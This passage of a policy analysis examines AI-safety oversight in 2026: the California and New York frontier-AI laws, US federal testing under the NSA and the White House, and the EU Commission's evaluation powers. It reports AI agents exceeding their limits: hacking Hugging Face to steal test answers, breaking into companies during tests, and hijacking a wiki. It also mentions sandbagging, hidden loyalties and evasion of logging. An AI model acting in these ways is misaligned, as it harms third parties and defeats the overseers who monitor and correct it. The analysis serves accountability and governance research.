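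The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company large enough to face it, whereas the EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its turnover. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In both states, only large developers face these penalties, although smaller developers of frontier models must also report incidents.

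As under the EU's AI Act, the penalties fall on the company, and officials cannot fine, suspend or remove an executive. The lawsuit might worry a guilty chief executive more than the penalty, because the attorney general's lawyers could demand documents and question him under oath.

### Employees who report their leaders

SB 53's special whistleblower rules protect "covered employees", defined as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who tests whether a model can help make biological weapons clearly qualifies. A security engineer who monitors how colleagues use the models probably does too. The two administrators in the hypothetical case may not qualify if their job is only to keep the servers running. Contractors are not covered because they are not employees.

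A covered employee may report the problem to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct it. She can use the state's existing whistleblower hotline. The developer must not retaliate against her or use a contract or policy to stop her from reporting. It must also inform covered employees of these rights, by displaying a notice at work or by writing to them every year.

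The list of permitted recipients omits the Office of Emergency Services, although that office receives the company's own reports. It also omits journalists and the outside evaluators involved in the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026. An employee who contacts any of them would have to look for protection elsewhere.

The special rules protect the security engineer only if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53's rules on frameworks, reports and statements. If she notices that several weeks of logs are missing, she could not easily show a danger, because she does not know what anyone did with the model. But if the framework requires logging, she can report that the company has broken its framework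 without knowing why the logs are missing.

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, an older law that covers employees in general, also protects the administrators when they report suspected violations of the law to the authorities. SB 53 expressly preserves their right to use that section to report breaches of the new rules. But if the company never promised to log internal use, they might have no violation to report.

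An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. She must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by the much higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons anyway. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether her treatment would discourage colleagues from using their rights. An appeal does not suspend that order. If she wins, the court may make the company pay her legal fees. These rules should make a chief executive more cautious about dismissing her, although suing a rich employer is still daunting.

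Large developers must also provide an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The developer must send the person who reported a monthly update on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, so a concern can reach the board even if middle managers don't want it to.

Under California's law, if an employee has alleged wrongdoing by an officer or director, the duty to share reports "shall not apply with respect to that officer or director". The other directors must still receive the report, which in the hypothetical case could give the board the reason to investigate that it would otherwise lack. This provision treats a company's leaders as possible wrongdoers more clearly than any other in the two state laws.

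This rule in SB 53 has several weaknesses, however. The company does not have to show the accused executive the report, but the rule does not forbid it from doing so. The general counsel, who is usually an officer and so would receive the report, could tell the chief executive about it the same day without breaking this rule. SB 53 also does not specify who should investigate, so the task could fall to someone whose pay and promotion depend on the accused. Reports may take up to three months to reach the directors, by which time the sessions could be over. If only three people knew about the sessions, the chief executive could easily guess who had complained.

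### How the RAISE Act differs

New York originally planned a somewhat tougher law. A 2025 State Senate bill would have let the attorney general read a developer's unredacted safety protocol on request. Governor Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", in a memorandum quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it after legislators agreed to change it. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) then replaced the text with one based largely on California's and dropped the attorney general's right to the unredacted protocol. Hochul signed this version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

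Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the frameworks that the two states require as identical, but the wording of the requirements differs slightly. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A vague framework might therefore be a little harder to defend in New York.

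The RAISE Act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. If the hypothetical chief executive ran an unreleased model only on servers in California, and no one in New York worked on it, the Act might not cover that model.

New York also requires large developers to register. From January 2027, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which they must renew every two years and whenever there is a material change. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it or has done so in the past five years, while a publicly traded one must name only owners of 50% or more.

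Anthropic, now a public company, would apparently fall under the looser rule. The Act does not make clear whether the founders' majority of votes on general matters counts as owning half of the developer, so Anthropic could file a statement with New York that names no owner.

To register, a developer only submits a statement and pays a share of the state's administrative costs, so registration resembles the supervision statute that Wills proposes only in form. The Act gives officials no express power to refuse registration because a company's safeguards are poor. If a developer fails to register or does not correct false information, officials can fine it $1,000 a day after a hearing. A company that ignored the rule for a year could owe $365,000 in daily fines.

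### Whether New York's office can examine developers

New York's Department of Financial Services runs the register through a new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). The department also supervises state-chartered banks, so it already had experienced examiners when the state chose it to oversee AI developers.

However, the RAISE Act does not give DIGIT the power to examine developers. The office receives registrations, incident reports and summaries of internal use. It must review the incident reports that developers send and may review those from the public. The Act gives it no right to enter a developer's premises, inspect its models or usage records, or interview its staff. The department has subpoena powers under its own financial laws, but the RAISE Act is part of the General Business Law and does not mention those powers. A developer could well challenge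 an attempt to use them.

DIGIT's most promising power is to make rules. It can decide what information a disclosure statement must contain, and can consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. For example, it could require developers to list every period in which they had switched off the logging of internal use. A company would still write its own list and might challenge the rule in court, but a chief executive who wanted to keep his sessions off the list would have to deceive the person preparing it or ask that person to lie. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power to add questions.

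If New York's attorney general, Letitia James, suspects a violation, she can use older laws to issue subpoenas in an investigation, as can her counterpart in California. On 17 November 2026 she announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, led by Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her office, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The unit was still hiring.

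James's office had already invited AI workers to report dangerous or illegal practices through a portal that accepts anonymous complaints. Her powers extend to hacking, fraud and breaches of privacy, as *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) explains. An executive who used a model to read a regulator's email could therefore face an investigation even though his conduct was not a reportable incident under the RAISE Act, but only if someone told James about it.

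The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York depend on section 740 of the state's Labor Law. It protects employees, former employees and many contractors who tell a public body about something they reasonably believe to be illegal or a substantial danger to public health or safety. They normally have to try to tell their employer first, but they can skip this step if they reasonably believe that it would lead to evidence being destroyed, or that their supervisor already knows and will not act. These exceptions would help an administrator whose chief executive was responsible for the wrongdoing. Unlike California's law, section 740 does not require AI companies to set up an anonymous channel or send reports to their directors.

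### What the public has learned so far

The public can read the companies' frameworks and transparency reports, but not the filings that would reveal most about insiders. California exempts incident reports, summaries of internal use and employees' reports to the authorities from its public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on incidents, and the attorney general must produce one on employees' reports. Both will contain only anonymised, aggregated information. Because there are so few large developers, officials may have to omit much of the detail to avoid identifying a company or an employee.

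The annual reports do not have to cover the summaries of internal use, so the public may never learn how thorough those summaries are. Attempts to collect a penalty would be easier to see, because California's attorney general has to file a civil suit. An informal inquiry that ended with a company quietly correcting its filing would be much harder for the public to detect.

On 21 September 2026, Hochul announced the first full-time employee of New York's DIGIT, deputy director Marc Gilman, who had been head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, and its first annual report is due in 2028. Hochul may seek further rules before then. On 24 November she said that AI regulation would be a key topic of her next annual address to the legislature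 (Wilson, 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*).

### Federal attempts to override state law

Both laws have faced the possibility of pre-emption, meaning that the federal government would override them. In July 2025, before either law existed in its final form, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Spangler reports that in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI and announced a task force to challenge inconsistent state laws in court.

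The order could not undo SB 53 or the RAISE Act by itself. Congress would have to pass a law that overrode them, or the administration would have to persuade a court that they conflicted with existing federal law or the constitution. In September 2026 a White House official repeated to Spangler the administration's argument that a patchwork of state laws would slow American innovation and let the strictest states set national policy. Hochul called Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility". In early December both laws still stood, and New York was registering developers for January.

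The strongest argument for a single federal law is that it would spare developers from describing the same risk to several states in slightly different words. California and New York reduced this problem by using nearly identical definitions. They also let officials accept a federal incident-reporting system in place of the state's own if the federal standards are at least as strict. New York would still require a copy of each report, while California could leave incident reporting entirely to the federal government.

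SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, and both California and New York exclude lawful federal activity from the definition of catastrophic risk. A secrecy clause in a military contract might therefore keep some internal use out of the summaries that California receives. The state would then know least about projects in which a developer's leaders work closely with the national government, and that kind of alliance could make a seizure of power more feasible.

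## US testing moves to the security agencies and the White House, June to November 2026

While the Trump administration argued against state AI laws, it was setting up a federal review. In June 2026 the president gave the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most secret networks, the central task of judging how well a model can hack. Over the following months CAISI, the Commerce Department's civilian testing centre, stopped publishing its findings and changed its name, and its staff were asked to report informally to the White House.

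### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. His administration had shelved a previous version after White House officials and companies worried that it would hold back innovation. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days with a new model before release, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). The final text cut this to 30 days.

The order, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the review in these steps:

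1. The NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop classified benchmarks, which measure how well AI models carry out cyber operations.
2. The NSA's director determines the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", after consulting other security and White House officials.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing qualifies.
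4. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which get early access partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

Developers can decline to take part at any stage, and the order expressly rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence. The Congressional Research Service warned that the review could miss dangers if major developers stayed away, the criteria were too narrow, or 30 days proved too short.

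The criteria measure only hacking, whereas the US institute's tests in 2024 also covered biology and AI development. Under the order, a model could be very good at helping someone build a biological weapon, or at manipulating ministers, without becoming a covered frontier model. The Commerce Department has only a consultative role in designing the process, although its centre has experience of testing models.

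The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the director set the threshold too high, a dangerous model would escape review, and few people outside the agency would know enough about the classified tests to point out the mistake.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. On 4 August, officials discussed it with executives from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). After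 the meeting, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that cheaper models that anyone can download would not need review.

Members of Congress attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc", according to Tucker's Defense One article *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026). In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) explains their argument that secrecy favoured the largest developers, because officials had mostly left smaller and open-source companies out of the talks. The text was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

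The order requires secrecy only for the benchmarking, not for the framework, which covers matters such as how a developer submits a model and who may see it. Without the framework's text, outsiders could not tell whether companies had agreed to anything about their own staff.

### What a 30-day review would show about insiders

The order mentions "insider-risk" once, among the conditions for the government's access to a model, which require the government to guard against its own dishonest employees while it holds the model. The order sets no matching condition for the developer, and it does not mention usage logs, staff or internal use.

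In the hypothetical case of the chief executive's unlogged sessions, the NSA might learn that the unreleased model existed and was good at hacking, which is more than the public would know. But the agency's testers, like the evaluators at the British and American institutes, would not see his sessions. If the company never planned to share the model with partners, there would be no release date from which to count back the 30 days.

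The Congressional Research Service expects participating companies to face more probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of their own adversarial tests. Questions about training data could conceivably expose a founder who had tried to give a model a hidden loyalty, but testers whose job is to measure a model's hacking ability would have little reason to ask about loyalty.

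The order also lets agencies share their assessments with developers. A company needs to know how dangerous its model is to protect it properly, but a chief executive with bad intentions would also learn from the assessments how useful the model would be to him for hacking.

The order also tells the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into a computer. An executive who used a model to get into a regulator's email could therefore go to prison, whereas the EU's AI Act and the California and New York laws penalise only the company. Prosecutors would still need evidence, which a review of the model's abilities would probably not give them.

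### Pressure behind a voluntary review

By the end of June, developers had reason to doubt that they could safely refuse the government. The administration had placed an export control order on Anthropic, and the company withdrew its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, by Gold for CNN, reports that officials then asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to a memo quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

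These events showed that the US government had much more influence over developers than the British institute, which could do nothing when Anthropic withheld a model. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

But the government used its influence to control who outside the company could have a model, and did not restrict what executives could do with it. A limited release can increase leadership risk because it prolongs the period when only the developer's staff, the government and a few partners have the model. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify such exclusive access as one of the conditions for a coup. Limiting the release may still be the right choice if the model would let thousands of strangers attack hospitals and banks, but it makes watching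 the few people with access more important.

### How CAISI became CAISSI

CAISI was in poor shape to do that monitoring. A new director started in April and lost the job within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, took over as acting director. These details come from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November.

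The centre also became less open. Rozen, Acharya and Shakil reported for Reuters in June that details of its May testing agreements had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had already urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

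In the autumn CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with the president's preferred term for AI. Its annual budget was about an eighth of the British institute's, according to the Associated Press.

The White House had played a larger part in running the centre since spring. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to manage it with him: Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports this, citing the news site The Information. A White House official told the site that poor coordination with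 the Commerce Department had made the move necessary.

Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

An informal arrangement is harder to examine than a formal transfer. If Congress moved the centre by law, the law would specify who could give the centre's staff orders. When a scientist officially reports to one superior but takes orders from another, an outsider may never find out which of the two superiors decided to withhold a report.

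Intelligence officials also gained influence over wider AI policy. In October Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI "czar" to coordinate federal policy. Clayton was also one of four officials Trump chose to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force has no statutory authority. On 9 October the force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. To make them comply, it would have to rely on the companies' promises or on another agency's powers.

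### The dispute over British testing

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from Cairncross's office and that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg. A senior administration official told Politico that the United States wanted time to secure its own systems before developers shared the models with partners. The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

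The request may be another reason Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute that month, besides the earlier trouble with agents during testing. When it announced the model, Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad. Politico reported that the company appeared to have complied with the request so far. Anthropic declined to comment.

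The American reason has some merit. If a new model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, each additional organisation that holds it creates another chance of a leak, and government networks need time to install fixes. Agents had also recently taken unauthorised actions during UK AISI's own tests. But the institute's value to Britain depends on early access, because British hospitals and banks run much of the same software and also need time to prepare.

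The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its position. According to a Reuters account of the story, carried by The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), developers could again give UK AISI models before release without going against the White House. The British government was meanwhile preparing to push for tougher AI security measures and international regulation (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). For about two weeks, US officials had, without any new law, openly discouraged British testers from examining the most powerful models.

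### Whether political leaders could steer the supervisor

Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that the White House could politicise the centre's decisions, or that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. They do not point to a particular report that anyone changed, but outsiders would have great difficulty detecting such a change because the centre has stopped publishing.

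Officials could steer a supervisor without asking anyone to lie. They could delay an awkward test, send the best staff to examine a company the president dislikes, or keep a finding classified until it no longer matters. Trusted partners get early access to a powerful model, which is commercially valuable, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that the order gives no criteria for becoming one. An administration could therefore reward its friends with partner status, and a developer that wanted favours of its own would have little reason to object.

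Political leaders might also join a company's leaders in misusing a model. Suppose the hypothetical chief executive ran his unlogged sessions at the private request of a senior official who wanted damaging material about political opponents. An examiner who found the gap in the logs would report it to her superiors. If they answered to that official, her report would warn the people she was investigating. The chief executive could also truthfully tell his administrators that the government knew about the work.

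The NSA also has a conflict of interest, even if everyone involved is honest. Its job includes breaking into foreign networks, so it has its own uses for a model that hacks well. On 5 June, three days after the executive order, Trump signed a memorandum directing the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The NSA may therefore be reluctant to offend the companies that supply them.

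People who favour closer ties to the White House reply that a small centre with $10 million a year needs powerful backers. They told the Associated Press that the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. A gain in authority is plausible, because developers changed their releases when the administration asked. There was less sign of extra funding by November. Congress controls the budget, and the executive order relied on funds that agencies already had.

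Independence from politicians also has dangers. A supervisor with no political support may depend on the goodwill of the companies it examines, as CAISI did when it tested models only by agreement. Voters also can't remove a scientist who has grown too friendly with a developer, as they can a president.

There is a good case for keeping some findings secret. A detailed report on how a model broke into a power company's network could help someone repeat the attack, and a developer that knew the test questions could train its model to do well on them. These risks don't justify withholding everything, because the names of the models tested, the length of access and the developer's response to the findings are seldom dangerous to publish. UK AISI has published hacking results while withholding biology results.

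### Ways to protect the testers' independence

A fixed term for the centre's director would make it harder for the president to punish an unwelcome finding. Governors of the Federal Reserve serve for up to 14 years, and the law allows a president to remove them only for cause. A fixed term alone gives much weaker protection. The director of the FBI has a ten-year term, but Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017 after less than four years. Congress might also struggle to protect a single director from removal without cause, because the Supreme Court struck down that protection for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2020.

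Regular publication protects findings more directly. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and share the data with the public. If the law required a report on every model tested, a missing report would be a warning. Members of Congress noticed when CAISI's reports stopped, even without such a law. But published results would mostly describe models, so readers would learn little about executives unless the testers had examined internal use.

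Findings that are too dangerous to publish can still be reported to Congress, whose intelligence committees already receive classified information. A useful report would list each time a political appointee asked the centre to delay, change or withhold a finding. However, a committee controlled by the president's party may not want to pursue the matter. An administration can also ignore a legal duty to inform Congress. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law required. A judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

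The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the NSA's process use outside assessors from federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have secure buildings and experience of similar work, and they do not depend on money from AI developers because their contracts restrict outside work. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, which would make favouritism easier to spot.

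These assessors could catch technical mistakes and resist pressure from companies, but they would be less able to resist pressure from the government, because the Defense Department would choose them and already pays for much of their work. If a president and a developer's leaders were working together, an examiner neither could dismiss would be a stronger check. In 2026 such examiners worked mainly for state governments, which lacked the power to inspect, and for authorities abroad.

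## The EU powers in use, July to December 2026

Unlike the British and American testing institutes, the European Commission can fine a developer that refuses to answer its questions or hand over a model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, dated 20 July 2026, sets out how officials may test models and what must happen before the Commission can impose a fine. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. By early December it had used them to send questions, but had announced no model evaluations or fines.

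### Access to a model

Article 92 of the AI Act gives source code as one example of what the Commission may request for an evaluation. Article 2 of the implementing regulation lists much more:

- internal access, as well as access through an API
- the model's weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is working
- every level of access that the provider gives its own employees

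Officials can ask for access that is not on the list, but it has to suit the purpose of the evaluation. For each evaluation, the Commission must issue a decision that specifies the access it wants, the conditions and the deadline. It can also set a minimum speed for that access, so a company cannot comply with a connection too slow to run thousands of tests.

Access to a model's weights allows some tests that API access does not. Evaluators can examine the model's internal activity while it produces an answer, or retrain a copy to see whether it has abilities it did not show. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, welcomed this access on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI. He cited a warning from METR, which tests AI models, that its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3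 was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning that METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately done badly.

The same access would help officials check a model for a secret loyalty to the company's founders, and would make it harder for a founder to submit a different version for testing. An official with access to the hosting infrastructure could calculate a digital fingerprint of the weights that the company's staff use, and check that the copy she is testing matches. She would still need a way to recognise the loyalty.

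### Tests that the developer cannot log

The Commission can also require a provider to switch off logging that would record the Commission's access, as far as this is necessary to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. Uuk supported this power because a company that watched the tests could learn what officials were looking for and adjust the model's behaviour.

CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, wanted the Commission to drop it. The association argued that logs are essential to security, that Article 55 of the Act itself requires providers to keep their models secure, and that other regulators may require the same logs. It suggested that the Commission could keep its tests confidential in a controlled environment with logging on.

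CCIA Europe's concern about insider risk is reasonable. An official or outside expert who can reach the weights without leaving a record could copy them. If a developer builds a way to exempt one user from logging, the hypothetical chief executive could also use it for his private sessions. The regulation does not require the Commission to log what its testers do or to tell the company's auditors afterwards which gaps in the logs it ordered, but doing so could reduce both dangers.

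### Outside experts

The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement or directly from the 60-member scientific panel. When it judges their independence, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It must also consider whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the past 12 months, though a recent contract does not automatically exclude an expert, and any earlier appointments by the Commission.

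Uuk considered these criteria weaker than those of the European Medicines Agency, which bars experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. He added that evaluators can also depend on AI companies through research grants or free computing power. But he accepted that few people are qualified, so he proposed allowing experts to come straight from AI companies until August 2028, with stricter rules afterwards. He also proposed barring experts from taking a job with a provider for 12 months after an appointment. The final regulation contains no such restriction, so an expert could join a developer three months after evaluating its model.

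CCIA Europe worried more about trade secrets, because the same expert might evaluate the models of several competitors. It also wanted companies to be able to object to an expert. Under the final text, companies may tell the Commission why they doubt an expert's independence, but they cannot veto the expert.

### Urgent orders and time to reply

Article 5 lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. It can do so only if it has made an initial finding that the provider has broken the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. The regulation's example is an order to keep a model off the market.

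CCIA Europe argued that this power is unlawful because the AI Act provides for interim measures against AI systems but not against models, and an implementing regulation cannot add to the law it implements. Uuk replied in effect that failures can spread very quickly from a model to the businesses and people who rely on it, so the Commission cannot always wait for a full investigation. That is a good reason to have the power, but it does not address the legal objection. The Act authorised the Commission to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and safeguards for proceedings, and an emergency ban is hard to describe as either. A developer that received one would very likely challenge it in court.

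The regulation mentions market bans only as one example. An urgent order to preserve all usage records would be much more helpful than a ban against a chief executive who uses a model privately.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. It normally has five years from the end of the conduct to impose the fine. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts this period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court. The Commission could therefore still fine the company if one of the two administrators in the hypothetical case spoke up three years later.

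Both organisations sent their comments on the draft in April 2026, and their submissions show what changed.

| Subject | Draft | CCIA Europe wanted | Uuk wanted | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee-level access | Included | An API as the preferred method | Included, with versions that lack safeguards | Included, if it suits the evaluation |
| Switching off logs of the Commission's access | Included | Removal | Included | Included, as far as necessary |
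| Experts' declarations of interest | Not required | No specific request | Required and public | Required |
| Interim measures | Before proceedings open | Removal, or at least a right to be heard | At any stage | Before proceedings open |
| Time to answer preliminary findings | 14 days | Four weeks, or up to two months | No specific request | 21 days |
| Published summaries of evaluations | Not required | No specific request | Required | Not required |

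The Commission kept its main powers and gave companies somewhat more time and procedural protection. Outsiders may not learn what an evaluation found, or even that one took place, because there is no duty to publish.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office had been talking to developers for a year before it could enforce anything. The European Commission calls these technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice". It expected to hold more of them after 2 August, and would use its formal powers where a dialogue was not enough. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes that first year of supervision as very cooperative. He is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, so he saw it from the companies' side.

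On 24 August the Office sent its first formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, explained them two days later in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. The Office also asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety and security. Virkkunen did not name these developers, and said the Office had left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them.

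On safety, the Office asked how developers protect their models from theft by people or AI, both physically and against hackers. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how companies monitor the use of a model once it is available to the public. In October Virkkunen added that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

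A truthful answer to the question about theft should cover an engineer who tries to copy the weights. But Virkkunen said the question about monitoring concerned public use. Her descriptions do not mention who inside a company uses unreleased models, or whether an executive can have record-keeping switched off.

### What a "simple request" means

The August letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. The term comes from EU competition law and also appears in the Digital Services Act. Under those laws, the Commission can fine a company for giving an incorrect or misleading answer to a simple request, but not for ignoring it. To compel a reply, the Commission must adopt a formal decision, after which it can also fine the company for not replying.

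The AI Act's rules on models do not make this distinction. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request under Article 91, without a separate decision first. In practice the Commission may still proceed in two steps. Euractiv reports that it can send a second request if the first goes unanswered, and that a company that ignores the second risks a fine. A developer therefore had good reason to answer the first request accurately.

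### The agents that broke out

OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face in July while trying to steal the hidden answers to a test they were taking, The Next Web reports. Anthropic announced on 30 July that Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests. By the next day, the Commission was in talks with both developers, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Officials told Reuters that both had informed them before the incidents became public.

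Self-reporting worked less well in another case. *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Benton, 2026) reported in September that the takeover had stayed secret for weeks. Members of the European Parliament called on the AI Office to use its new powers and stop relying on companies to report such attacks.

By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) summarises a Commission spokesperson's later description of the questions. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models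 are becoming technically harder to monitor.

The number of incidents is particularly useful to ask for because the Commission can fine a company that gives a false total. In the same month, members of the scientific panel told Virkkunen that many incidents might be going unreported. But these questions concerned agents that acted against their developers' wishes. A case in which a model obeyed a chief executive would not count, so the company could truthfully leave it out of the total.

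### Whether the Act covers the incidents

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made the legal dispute public on 14 October. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The agents escaped during tests, before the models were on the EU market. Scannell thought it a stretch to claim that a company puts an agent into service when it escapes.

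An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The breach at Hugging Face had affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison explains why the Commission wants to act, but the exemption for research and testing ends when a company places a model on the market or puts it into service, not when someone suffers harm. Scannell's reading therefore seems closer to the wording of the Act. The Commission's guidelines give it a somewhat stronger argument, because they extend the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk to the months before release. On that view, a developer that tests a dangerous model in a poorly secured environment and later sells it has broken Article 55, whether or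 not the model escapes. People familiar with the matter similarly told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The July incidents also happened before the Commission had the power to impose fines. The duties under Article 55 had applied for almost a year, but a developer could argue that a fine for conduct before 2 August would be retroactive. The Commission might reply that poor security had continued after that date, but it would have to prove this.

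MLex (2026) reported that lawmakers and legal experts were asking in September whether the EU should update the law to cover models in testing. An amendment would be clearer than a broad interpretation of the current law, but would probably take years.

The outcome also matters for risks from a company's leaders. If the Act applies only when an agent escapes and affects the EU market, it won't cover the chief executive's unlogged sessions as long as they have no visible effect. But if the duty to assess risk covers a model's whole life, the Office could ask how the company controls everyone who can use an unreleased model, including him.

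On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Opening proceedings would not establish that either company had broken the law. Before imposing a fine, the Commission would still have to send preliminary findings and wait at least three weeks for an answer, so a fine in 2026 was very unlikely.

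### The whistleblower tool

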